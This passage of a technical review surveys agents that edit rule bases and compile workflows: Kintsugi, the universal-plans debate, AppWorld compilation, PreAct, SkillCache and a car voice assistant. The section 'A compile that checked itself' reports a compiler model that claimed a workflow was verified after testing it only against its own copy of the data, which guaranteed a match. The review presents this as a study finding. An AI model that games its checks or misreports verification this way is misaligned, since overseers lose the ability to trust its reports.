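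The executor solved 1,997 of 2,000 simulated planning problems (99.85%) from Predicators. In the painting problems, the agent has to wash an object before drying it, open a box's lid before putting the object inside, and grasp the object in a way that suits its destination. Rules capture this sort of knowledge easily, and once the knowledge base included these conditions, the executor solved all 500 painting problems.

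All three failures were in the problem family pybullet_cover, where a simulated arm has to carry out the plan. The executor solved all 500 problems in the abstract version of the same task, so the failures probably came from the arm's control and not from the plan.

RoboSuite is a harder test of physical skill. The executor succeeded in 68 of 75 runs across 15 tasks. It failed once at opening a door, once at fitting two nuts, and in all five attempts at tool_hang, the frame-and-tool task on which the verifier had rejected several edits.

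The arm has to keep the frame in contact with the stand while turning it and sliding it into a narrow gap. None of the available skills does this reliably. A rule can choose when to call a skill and which object to use it on, but if the insertion movement pushes the frame back out, calling the skill at a better moment may not help. Some of the rejected edits had this result.

The limit applies to every knowledge base that uses the same skills. If $\Sigma$ is the set of all possible strategies for choosing among those skills, then

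$$\Pr(\text{success} \mid K) \le \max_{\sigma \in \Sigma} \Pr(\text{success} \mid \sigma).$$

The rules in $K$ are one such strategy, so they cannot outperform the best one. If even the best strategy nearly always fails, the skills have to change. Kintsugi's editor can add a skill built from existing movements, but that doesn't help if those movements are too weak or imprecise.

The problem is even clearer in a simulated kitchen, where the robot still opened a cabinet door in only 0 to 2 of 20 runs after 38 attempted edits. The editor had identified the right goal and proposed ways to grip the handle and recover lost contact. Cao and colleagues blame three properties of the controller: how strongly it corrects position errors, the largest command it can send, and how quickly it can follow a changing command. If the door needs more force than the controller can produce, a rule to pull harder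 has no effect.

The occasional successes complicate this explanation because they suggest that the controller can sometimes open the door. The thirty-eight failed edits also don't rule out a useful edit. Running the same rules with a stronger controller would test the explanation directly. If the success rate rose sharply, that would mean the controller was the main obstacle.

### What people supplied

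Before Kintsugi's editor can propose anything, people have to write an interface contract for the environment. Its contents differ between a text game and a robot simulator:

| Part of the contract | ALFWorld | RoboSuite |
|---|---|---|
| State | the game's text and list of acceptable commands | object data straight from the simulator |
| Facts and predicates | code that tracks objects and tests conditions | partly separate Python code for each task |
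| Actions | skills such as OPEN, TAKE and PUT | a fixed robot and controller, with code for particular tasks |
| Success signal | the game's "won" flag | a success test for each task |

Some of the supplied ALFWorld skills contain a lot of knowledge about the tasks. For example, GOTO_PROCESS_TOOL takes the agent to the tool that the task requires, such as the microwave for heating, and the supplied predicate `at_process_tool` is true when the agent has arrived. The rule GoToProcessTool only has to state when to use the skill, because someone had already decided that "the tool for this process" was a useful idea.

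The starting scaffold won no games until the editor added rules, so the contract alone doesn't explain the wins. But the rise from 0 to 134 games doesn't measure the editor's contribution alone either, because adding the last missing part can make a system work even when the other parts are also necessary. GPT-4o's two attempts, one with the fuller contract and one without it, show how much the contract's detail can matter.

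The editor can supply some of these parts itself, as GPT-5.5 did with predicates and skills in MetaWorld. A fuller test would be to remove task-specific skills such as GOTO_PROCESS_TOOL from ALFWorld, leave only the plain commands, and check whether the editor could rebuild the skills.

Cao and colleagues compare the contract to a robot's manual and count it as "substrate, not learned policy content". This reasonably separates what the editor was given from what it learned. But a company that wants to use the method has to pay for both, and each new environment needs its own contract.

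The contract also hides the problem of perception. In the robot experiments, the software reads the state of the objects from the simulator, whereas a real robot would have to estimate it from cameras and other sensors. Suppose a task depends on 50 observations and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and any error ruins the run, it succeeds in only

$$0.99^{50} \approx 61\%$$

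of runs, even with perfect rules. A real system could recover from some errors by looking again, but the rules for doing so would also need testing.

Perception errors could also mislead the editor. If a camera misses a cup, the rollout may look as if the agent needs a better search rule. The editor could then add a rule that hides the fault on the test tasks and causes problems on other tasks. For future work, Cao and colleagues propose keeping separate versions of the perception system, comparing its output with labelled examples, and adding visual cases to the protected bank.

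### When no rule matches

If no other rule applies in ALFWorld, the executor falls back on the command "look", which describes the surroundings again but changes nothing in the room. Unless the description contains something new, the executor issues "look" again at the next step, and this can continue until the agent has used all fifty commands.

An unfamiliar situation can also satisfy the conditions of an existing rule. Suppose the goal cabinet is locked, and the knowledge base has no predicate for locks. OpenGoalRecep still applies because the cabinet is closed and belongs to a type that opens. The command fails, and the agent gets stuck in the same kind of loop as when it had no rule for opening the cabinet. The fallback to the game's list of acceptable commands might break the loop, but it doesn't make the agent look for a key.

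A monitor could stop the agent after three failed attempts. This is useful in a real deployment, where repeating an action might damage something. But the monitor wouldn't supply a new plan, so someone would still have to decide what the agent does next.

### The dispute over universal plans

Researchers argued about this limitation long before language models. *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) proposed a plan that specifies a reaction to each anticipated situation instead of one sequence of actions. If something unexpected moves a block, the robot checks the new situation and follows the reaction for it. A planning program can build these reactions from descriptions of what each action requires and changes.

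Matthew Ginsberg (not the Ginsberg who worked on SEEK2) objected in *Universal Planning* in 1989 that such a plan would usually be far too large. If a robot has $n$ yes-or-no sensors and every combination of readings is possible, it needs a decision for each of $2^n$ situations. If it can also switch each of $a$ actions on or off, there are $(2^a)^{2^n}$ possible plans.

He compared this with the number of circuits that could store a plan. A circuit of $g$ simple gates has 16 possible types for each gate. It also has $2g+a$ connections, each of which can come from any of $g+n$ signals. There are enough circuits to represent every plan only if

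$$16^g (g+n)^{2g+a} \ge (2^a)^{2^n}.$$

For a single yes-or-no action, a plan picked at random almost certainly needs about 31,000 gates with 20 sensors, 20 million with 30, and 15 billion with 40, although some plans need far fewer.

Chapman replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989) that useful behaviour is nothing like a random plan. The same counting argument would make computer vision or business data processing look impossible, because both have enormous numbers of possible inputs. These tasks are manageable because their inputs have structure and many differences between inputs don't matter.

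Ginsberg's example was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which has more than $9! = 362{,}880$ possible situations. Chapman's program Blockhead copied a stack in a world of 45 blocks, with about $10^{56}$ arrangements, using a decision circuit of only 152 gates. Blockhead finds the next letter needed, removes whatever is on top of that block, and adds the block to the new stack. It works without information about how the other blocks are arranged. It also keeps a few markers on important places in the scene, so it has some memory, unlike the plans in Ginsberg's argument.

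Blockhead's small circuit depends on a capable visual system, which can find a block with a given letter and report when a marker is over empty space. Chapman let this system read the simulated blocks directly instead of recognising them in an image. Ginsberg had already criticised another researcher's solution on similar grounds, because its sensors reported how much of "fruitcake" was complete and which block to move first. The criticism also applies to Kintsugi, whose thirteen rules are enough for ALFWorld partly because the supplied predicates and skills have already reduced each game to a few relevant facts.

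General rules also save space. *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (Schoppers, 1994) showed that plans with variables, which can refer to "the block to move" instead of naming every block, grow roughly as $N^3$ for $N$ blocks, while the number of situations grows roughly as $N^N$. For nine blocks, ignoring constant factors, that is 729 compared with 387 million. Kintsugi saves space in the same way when one rule for "the tool for this process" covers cleaning, heating and cooling.

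Structure doesn't make every planning problem easy, however. Jonsson and Bäckström proved in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* that some kinds of problem almost certainly have no universal plan that is small, fast and able to reach the goal whenever it is reachable. A plan is small and fast if its size and decision time grow no faster than a polynomial in the problem's size $n$, such as $n^3$.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a planning task. The agent sets each variable to true or false, marks the conditions that its choices satisfy, and reaches the goal when it has marked them all. With $n$ variables, a solution takes at most $8n^3 + 2n$ actions. A small, fast universal plan could therefore solve every puzzle of this type quickly, which would overturn a widely held assumption in complexity theory. This obstacle disappears if the plan can be either large or slow, because the agent can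 then look up its next action in an enormous table or run a slow planner before each action.

This result matters little for putting cups in cabinets, where a short routine works in every room. It would matter for an agent that had to solve difficult scheduling puzzles, because even extensive editing is unlikely to produce a short list of quick rules that solves all of them. The executor can do some planning itself, as it does with TextCraft's recipes, so the knowledge base doesn't need to store an answer for every inventory.

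Kintsugi also doesn't try to cover every situation in advance. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) describes universal plans as stored reactions that use more space to save time. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989) distinguishes plans that cover all situations from those that store earlier planning results for only some. Rules added in response to observed failures are of the second kind. Their number depends on how many different repairs the agent needs, which can be far smaller than the number of possible states.

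The objection about size therefore has little force against Kintsugi on tasks like ALFWorld. Ginsberg accepted that an agent could plan in advance for all reasonably likely events, but he warned that when something sufficiently unexpected happens, the agent must either plan again or remain limited by its designers' earlier decisions. He imagined a baby who keeps moving the blocks. A person might carry both blocks at once or shut the baby in another room, but a fixed policy can use such a solution only if someone has provided for it.

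An earlier system came closer to combining the two approaches. *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans* (Schoppers, 1989) describes an executor that could usually search for something to do before it had a plan, although the result might be late or seriously wrong. A planner then added rules to help it avoid bad choices. Kintsugi adds rules in much the same way, but in ALFWorld it has no general search to fall back on.

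How much this matters depends on how often new kinds of trouble appear. Suppose there are 1,000 rare problems, each of which occurs in one run out of 10,000, and no run has more than one. Together they affect 10% of runs. If the editor correctly repairs every problem after seeing it once, the expected share of runs with an unrepaired problem after $m$ runs is

$$0.10 \times (1 - 0.0001)^m.$$

That is still 9% after 1,000 runs and 3.7% after 10,000. ALFWorld has only six kinds of task, so three rounds of editing were enough to cover them. A household robot would face many more rare problems, and it would need a safe way to stop when it meets a new one and pass the decision to a person, a planner or a language model.

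## Compiled workflows that keep some model calls, and when they pay

A task may consist mostly of routine steps but include one judgement that nobody can write as a rule. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 compile the routine steps into code and keep a language model for the rest. The code controls the sequence and, at fixed points, makes a bounded model call, in which the model answers one question in a preset format.

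Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, give an example from American health insurance, where some drugs need the insurer's approval. The patient's chart is free text, so a model reads it and returns four values: whether the patient has type 2 diabetes, a blood-sugar measure called A1C, the body-mass index (BMI), and whether the treatments that the insurer wants tried first have failed. Code then applies the coverage rule:

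$$\text{approve} = \text{diabetes} \ \vee\ (\text{BMI} \ge 30 \wedge \text{earlier treatment failed}).$$

The insurer can test this rule on every combination of answers without calling a model, but checking the answers is harder. The printed program sends a case to a person if the A1C is outside the range 3 to 20, although the rule never uses the A1C. The rule does use the BMI, which the specification requires to be between 10 and 100. The printed program doesn't check this, though the extraction step, whose code the paper doesn't print, may do so. A range check catches only impossible values. If the model reads a BMI of 31 as 29, the value passes the check and the patient may wrongly be refused.

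In *Compiled AI*, a model writes the code, whereas *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) starts from a procedure defined by experts and calls the model only for tasks such as interpreting an error log. On TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trip planning under constraints, 35.56% of its plans passed, compared with 18.00% for a system of cooperating model-based agents that used the same model. Constraint violations fell from 275 to 11. Code can reject any restaurant that is already in the plan, while a model may repeat one even if the prompt tells it not to. Nearly two thirds of the plans still failed the final test, so enforcing the rules was often not enough to produce a good trip.

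### EXECUTE, DECIDE and GENERATE

García-Carrasco and colleagues restrict what a model call can do more tightly. Their compiler, a language-model agent, reads records of successful runs and writes a graph with three types of node. An engine, which is ordinary software, follows the graph from node to node.

| Node | What it does | What answers it | What can check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXECUTE | calls an app or computes a value | code | the state of the system it changes |
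| DECIDE | answers one question by a listed label, a point on a scale or a probability | a specialised decision model | the permitted answers |
| GENERATE | writes or extracts open-ended text | a generative model | the required format only |

Suppose a user asks the phone to move the wake-up alarm 40 minutes earlier and disable the others. In the paper's simplified graph, an EXECUTE node lists the alarms. A DECIDE node then picks the one the user means from that list or answers "none of these". If the answer is "none of these", a GENERATE node writes an explanation and the run ends. Otherwise another DECIDE node determines whether the alarm moves earlier or later, and EXECUTE nodes set it, disable the rest and mark the task complete. An engineer can confirm before running the graph that no path calls a model more than twice.

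The format requires a DECIDE node to return one of its listed labels. The engine looks up the branch for that label, and any other answer stops the run with an error. If a model could reply in free text, such as "probably the 7 a.m. one, unless the user means the gym alarm", another model would have to interpret the reply. The check cannot detect a wrong choice from the list, so picking the gym alarm when the user meant the 7 a.m. one would still pass.

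In the workflows that the compiler produced, all of a DECIDE node's labels led to the same next node, although the format allows them to lead to different ones. Code then compared the label with the data and chose the branch, so the model only turned a phrase such as "wake-up" into a value that code could use.

Other compilers keep different model calls. The programs in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) operate software through its screen, and can branch on a model's yes-or-no answer about whether the screen satisfies a condition written in English. The set of answers is fixed here too, but the condition can be vague. *TraceCompiler* (2026) classifies each argument of each call as a constant, part of the user's request, an earlier result, something computed from these, or the output of a model. Only an argument of the last type needs a model at run time.

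*FlashScript* (Sabouri, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to remove model calls from a compiled program. The program can store an answer and reuse it when a condition holds, such as a lookup table that maps "LA" to the Los Angeles sheet. A rule can replace a repeated judgement, and one call can answer several independent questions. On 120 data-analysis tasks, the compiled programs were right in every run with an average of 1.5 calls. However, rules had replaced every judgement in the middle of these programs, leaving model calls only for interpreting requests and wording replies. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about tasks that need real judgement in the middle.

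### The AppWorld test

AppWorld is a simulated set of nine everyday apps. Its tests check the final state of the apps' databases, including any changes the agent should not have made. García-Carrasco and colleagues used three task families: following artists of a given genre who have enough followers, moving an alarm, and removing songs released before or after a given year. They generated 76 instances, recorded an agent solving 46 of them, and held out the other 30, ten from each family.

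The compiled workflows solved all 30 held-out instances, and the agent solved 29. In its one failure, the agent changed the alarms correctly but returned "22:30" where the task expected no answer. The median workflow run cost $0.000023, about 98 times less than the agent's $0.002276, and took 0.6 seconds instead of 46. The song workflow called no model because code could read the year and the comparison from the sentence. The artist workflow made one call, to match the requested genre to those in the app, and the alarm workflow made two.

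Thirty successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as 90%, by the usual bound. The held-out tasks were also only partly new, since every instruction in them appeared in at least one recorded run. The test shows that the workflows can handle new users, dates and databases, but it doesn't show whether they can handle new wording.

Wording does matter, as the results with fewer recorded runs show:

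| Recorded runs given to the compiler | Artists | Alarms | Songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10/10 | 4/10 | 2/10 |
| 3 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| 5 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| 10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| all | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |

The compiler cannot determine from a single run which details belong to the procedure and which belong to that request. If the user in that run moved a wake-up alarm earlier, a workflow that always moves wake-up alarms earlier would fit the run. Sabouri and colleagues found that programs written from one run alone worked on that run's request but failed on some unseen ones. Programs written from the request template, which marks the parts that vary, solved every unseen request. Three runs were enough in AppWorld because the families vary in few ways, but a detail that stayed constant in the first three runs could still be fixed in the workflow.

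García-Carrasco and colleagues also compiled each family three times from the same recordings. All nine workflows solved their ten held-out instances, but they ranged from 13 to 20 nodes and differed in which steps used a model. The results are encouraging for reliability, but the variation makes review harder. An engineer who has approved one version would have to read the next almost from the beginning, whereas a typed edit in Kintsugi changes only a named entry.

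To find the source of the saving, they changed one part of the system at a time:

| What ran the 30 tasks | Solved | Input tokens per run | Mean cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model call with all the recorded runs in the prompt | 30 | 115,076 | $0.008056 |
| The original agent | 29 | 90,021 | $0.002644 |
| Compiled workflow, large model for DECIDE | 30 | 255 | $0.000132 |
| Compiled workflow, specialised model for DECIDE | 30 | 452 | $0.000019 |

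Giving the decisions to a large model made a run of the compiled workflow seven times as expensive, but it still cost a twentieth as much as an agent run. Most of the saving therefore comes from not sending a long history to a model at every step. The prompt with all the recordings also solved every task, so compiling reduced the cost but wasn't needed for success.

### A compile that checked itself

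In an early run of this study, a compiler reported a workflow as verified after testing it on its own copy of the data. The compiler was supposed to run the workflow against the simulated apps and compare the resulting changes with the recorded ones. Its copy contained only artists from the recordings, so the changes were certain to match.

García-Carrasco and colleagues responded by adding to the specification that operations are the workflow's only way to read or change the system. This worked in the later compiles, but it is still an instruction to a language model. The engine checks the graph's form, and the compiler decides when the behaviour is right. In Kintsugi the editor cannot alter the verifier, so the same trick would be much harder. The 30 held-out tests are sound evidence because the compiler had no access to them, but a company would need a similar independent test for each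 workflow it compiled.

In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens and colleagues check generated code in four stages. A security stage scans it for dangerous constructs, a syntax stage checks that it parses and that its types agree, an execution stage runs it on test data in a sandbox, and an accuracy stage compares its output with known answers. If the code fails a stage, the model rewrites it using the error message.

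They tested this on 400 function-calling tasks, which require choosing the right function for a request in English and filling in its arguments. The method completed 384. The 16 failures all passed the syntax and execution stages, so without the accuracy stage they would have run normally and returned wrong answers. The paper reports 100% reliability for the other 384, but that is much less impressive if the accuracy stage used the same requests, because a program that has just produced the right answer to a request will produce it again.

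The invoice experiment is a better argument for bounded calls. It covers 5,680 invoices with varied layouts and poor scans:

| Method | Key fields right | Line items right | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text patterns, no model | 20.3% | 59.7% | 0.6 ms |
| Compiled program with bounded model calls | 80.0% | 80.4% | 2,695 ms |
| Model called directly | 80.0% | 74.5% | 6,339 ms |

Fixed patterns found only 10.1% of customer names and 9.2% of currency amounts. Adding bounded model calls raised accuracy on key fields by almost 60 points, exactly matching an ordinary model call. The compiled program was more accurate than the ordinary call on line items and had a shorter median time. However, about a tenth of the invoices needed retries, which raised its mean time to over ten seconds.

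### How many runs repay the compile

Let $C$ be the cost of compiling, $a$ the cost of an agent run and $r$ the cost of a workflow run. After $N$ runs, compiling has cost $C + Nr$ in total, and the agent would have cost $Na$. The two are equal when

$$N^* = \frac{C}{a - r}.$$

For the alarm workflow, $C$ is $0.063, including the recorded runs. An agent run costs $0.001573 and a workflow run costs $0.000034, so the workflow breaks even after about 41 runs ($N^*$). The songs and artists workflows break even after 31 and 50 runs. If the agent made the recordings while doing useful work, their cost is already paid. Counting only the compile cost, $N^*$ falls to about 27 for alarms, 13 for songs and 32 for artists.

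When a workflow run costs almost nothing, making it cheaper barely changes the result. $N^*$ is then close to $C/a$, the number of agent runs that the compile's budget would have bought. This explains why published figures differ so much:

| Source | Cost of compiling | Saving per run | Runs to repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| García-Carrasco and colleagues, alarms | $0.063 | $0.0015 | 41 |
| Trooskens and colleagues, function calls | 9,600 tokens | 552 tokens | 17 |
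| Ming and colleagues, successful compiles | 137,000–3,424,000 weighted tokens | about 10,000–650,000 weighted tokens | 1.4–15.5 |
| Ni and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 | $1.33 | $0.91 | 1.5 |

The last row comes from *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Their system, SkillCache, compiles one completed run into a mix of programs and steps that a model carries out. Across 87 tasks, the agent's first run cost $1.21 on average, about as much as a compile, so the compile paid for itself almost immediately. The AppWorld agent used a far cheaper model, and a compile cost about the same as 12 to 31 of its runs.

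#### Checking the figure of 17

Trooskens and colleagues calculate their figure as $9{,}600/552 \approx 17.4$, which assumes that the same compiled program handles every request. Their function-calling tasks don't seem to repeat like this. The paper reports 16 failures in 400 compilations, which implies that each task was compiled separately. The experiment would then have used $400 \times 9{,}600 = 3.84$ million tokens, compared with 220,800 for calling the model directly.

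The program would save tokens if users kept asking for the same function with different arguments. But without a model, it would have to read those arguments from new sentences, the step where the AppWorld workflows compiled from a single run went wrong. The invoice program does handle thousands of invoices, but it calls a model for each one, so $r$ is no longer zero, and the paper gives no token counts from which to calculate a saving.

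The dollar comparison also uses an outdated price. Trooskens and colleagues estimate the monthly cost of a million requests at $22,000 with direct calls and $555 with compiled code, a ratio of 40. They assume that Claude Opus 4.5 costs $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds*, those were the prices of the earlier Opus 4, and Opus 4.5 costs $5 and $25. With the correct prices and the same $500 for servers on both sides, the monthly costs are about $7,670 and $518, a ratio of 15. At Opus 5.5's prices of $4 and $20, the ratio would be 12 if the token counts stayed the same. Compiling still looks much cheaper at that volume, provided the requests repeat.

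#### Failed compiles and tasks that stop coming

A break-even figure based only on successful compiles is too optimistic. Ming, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?*, recorded 20 attempts to compile tasks on phones, desktops and websites, and only 11 produced a program that passed its checks. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, there are on average $(1-p)/p$ failures for each success, so the expected cost of getting a working program is

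$$B = C + \frac{1-p}{p}\, C_{\text{fail}}.$$

Three of DeepSeek's seven attempts succeeded. The median successful attempt used 259,000 tokens, and the median failed attempt used 1,701,000. With those figures, $B$ is about 2.5 million tokens, nearly ten times what a successful attempt uses alone. This is only an illustration, since the failures came from different tasks and some tasks may never compile, even with repeated attempts.

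A company also doesn't know in advance how often a task will return. Ming and colleagues simulated several decision rules using measured costs and the order of arrivals in hospital, purchasing and Wikipedia records. Compiling every task as soon as it had three recorded runs cost more than never compiling in all twelve comparisons. Their own rule compiles a task only after the expected saving exceeds $B$, and it limits total spending to 25% more than the agent alone would have cost. It saved 17.3% on average, but on the hospital records it cost slightly more than the agent alone.

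None of these figures includes people's time. García-Carrasco and colleagues had to settle three questions about how their workflows connect to AppWorld, and they wasted one compile on each before writing down the answer. Each compile cost only $0.04 to $0.07, so an hour of an engineer's work would cost far more than all the model calls in their break-even calculation.

### Handing a case back to the agent

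A compiled workflow also needs a plan for cases it does not fit. When a step fails in SkillCache, the model performs only that step, using the original written instructions, and the programs continue from the next one. This happened in 11 of 481 later runs.

The method works for failures that software can detect. Before storing a workflow, SkillCache replays it on the original request, so a program that hard-codes that request's values passes. Ni and colleagues found three such workflows when they changed the requests. The programs ran without an error and gave the old request's answer, so no request was handed back. SkillCache also never checks whether the original run was correct, so a workflow compiled from a wrong run can repeat the mistake.

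#### PreAct: checking the screen before each action

*PreAct* (Li, 2026) describes an agent that operates phones, desktops and websites by tapping and typing. After a successful run, a model turns the record of that run into a state machine, a graph in which each state has a screen check and each link has an action. On later runs, software performs an action only if the screen passes the check. If the check fails, the full agent takes over from the current screen. Replays were 8.5 to 13 times faster than the agent.

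The printed program for adding a contact shows how weak such checks can be. After typing the first name, it checks that the "Last name" field is visible, not that the first name appears on the form. The last state has no check for the new contact. One stored program of this kind went through every step and pressed "Save" but created no contact.

Li's remedy is to rerun each new program from a clean start and store it only if the benchmark's own test confirms the result. To measure the effect, Li gave the agent the same tasks twice, with and without this requirement:

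| Benchmark | Tasks | Change on second attempt, with rerun | Change without rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 15 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 6 | +0.2 | −2.4 |
| WebArena (website) | 12 | −4.0 | −5.75 |

Without the rerun, faulty programs accumulated and the agent did worse on tasks it had already seen. On the website, the requirement rejected about 83% of the programs, and PreAct at first had no fallback. Once it called the full agent instead, the loss shrank from 4.0 tasks to 1.0.

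The check before each action had a smaller measured benefit. It increased the number of tasks completed by an average of 0.67 across three paired AndroidWorld runs, which could be chance. Few of these short tasks go wrong halfway through, so they are a poor test of the check.

Rerunning a program is safe only if the environment can be reset. Outside a benchmark, testing a program that sends a payment would send the payment again. Li suggests checking the result without repeating the action, or using a trial mode, but did not build either. The stored programs also transferred badly to new tasks. On 30 unfamiliar desktop tasks, the agent solved about 67% in a single run without stored programs, but 55.6% with programs from other tasks available, partly because it sometimes picked a program that didn't fit.

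#### Progressive Crystallization: promotion and demotion

*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a system at Microsoft that handles faults in a cloud network. A new kind of fault goes to an agent, which can read data freely but needs a person's approval to change anything. If the agent keeps solving that kind of fault the same way, the system promotes the procedure to a hybrid workflow, in which a model only interprets or classifies. After more successes, the system promotes the procedure to code that calls no model.

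| Promotion | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Agent to hybrid | at least 10 successful runs, the same actions in at least 90% of them, no safety violations |
| Hybrid to deterministic | at least 50 successful runs, at least 99% consistent classifications, all tests passed without the model, human review |

The system demotes a procedure when it fails or when a test of it fails. In one case, a firmware update changed the format of a command's output, and the deterministic code could no longer read it. The system demoted the procedure to hybrid, the model handled the new format, and the system promoted the procedure again after a series of runs without failures. This worked because the code failed visibly. If the update had swapped two columns of numbers, the code might have read the wrong one without an error, and only a test of the result would have triggered a demotion.

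Over eight months, the share of faults handled by deterministic code rose from zero to about 45%, with another 30% going to hybrid workflows. The cost per fault fell by more than 70% while the number of faults doubled. The change in the mix could produce a saving of that size. Malik puts an agent run at 10,000 to 50,000 tokens and a hybrid run at 1,000 to 5,000. Using the midpoints, the average falls from 30,000 tokens to

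$$0.45 \times 0 + 0.30 \times 3{,}000 + 0.25 \times 30{,}000 = 8{,}400,$$

a reduction of 72%. Still, this is one author's account of one company's system, with no comparison group, and cheaper models or easier faults could have contributed. Malik also argues that each promotion preserves or improves safety because the procedure becomes easier to reproduce and inspect. That holds only if the rule is right, since a wrong rule makes the same mistake every time.

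### A model that acts under compiled rules

Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic (2026) reverse the arrangement in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*. In their voice assistant for cars, a language model chooses every action, and compiled rules check each choice before it takes effect.

At the start of a conversation, a model translates the manufacturer's policy from English into rules that software can apply. One rule requires the assistant to close any window more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. Suppose the four windows are 25%, 100%, 0% and 10% open, and the model proposes only to turn on the air conditioning. The software predicts the car's state after that action, finds two windows over the limit, and returns the exact commands for closing them. The model then revises its proposal. If the model had also proposed opening all the windows, the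 software would have predicted that too and returned commands to close all four.

Twenty-five other checks test, for example, whether an identifier came from an earlier result and whether the user agreed to an action that needs consent. A second model can confirm or dismiss uncertain warnings, but it cannot overrule definite ones.

In a competition with 30 hidden tasks, the assistant solved 53.3% in all three attempts, one task more than the organisers' baseline, which solved 50.0%. The gap was wider for tasks solved at least once, at 80.0% compared with 66.7%. The assistant used 362,000 tokens per attempt, compared with 82,000 for the baseline, and took 19.2 seconds per turn, compared with 3.2, which is a long wait for a driver. The checks caught many mistakes, but they could not make the model propose the same actions each time. They also could not determine whether the assistant should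 have asked a question when a request was ambiguous.

The printed procedure is also less strict than a gate. It allows a limited number of revisions. If definite errors remain after those, it makes one more revision and releases the result without checking it. Kintsugi can reject an edit and keep the old policy, but the assistant has to respond because a driver is waiting. For actions that could cause harm, refusing would be safer than releasing an unchecked command.

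### What software can still check

These systems leave different things open to verification:

| System | Fixed before the run | The model's part | What software can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed graph | every step and branch | choosing a label or writing text | that the label is permitted or the text has the right format |
| Compiled AI | the steps and decision rules | extracting values | the type and range of each value |
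| PreAct | screen checks and actions | none until the agent takes over | that the expected element is on the screen |
| Progressive Crystallization, hybrid stage | the steps and permitted actions | interpreting and classifying | the format of each action |
| In-car assistant | rules about actions | choosing every action | each proposed action that a rule covers |

Closed lists of answers make a workflow much easier to test. If a workflow makes $k$ decisions with $m$ possible labels each, there are at most $m^k$ combinations of answers. The alarm workflow has two decisions with two labels each, so an engineer can supply all four combinations by hand and confirm that the code handles each one correctly. The same approach works for the insurance rule, but not for an agent that writes its next action freely, because nobody can list everything it might write.

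The model can still pick the wrong label. If each answer is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, a workflow with two calls gets both right in 98% of runs. An agent that needs ten correct choices in a row gets them all right in about 90% of runs, although it may notice a mistake and recover, which a fixed workflow usually can't. An engineer can measure a call's accuracy by labelling a few hundred requests by hand and running only that call on them. For a WebShop purchase, the model might instead have to choose which of twenty jackets best fits the request, and people would often disagree about the right label.

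Once a workflow hands a case back to a full agent, none of these guarantees about the path apply. The cases handed back are also likely to be the unusual ones, with which the agent has the least experience. Malik's system therefore keeps human approval for the agent's changes, and PreAct reruns the agent's solution before storing it. Only the approval comes early enough to prevent harm from an irreversible action.
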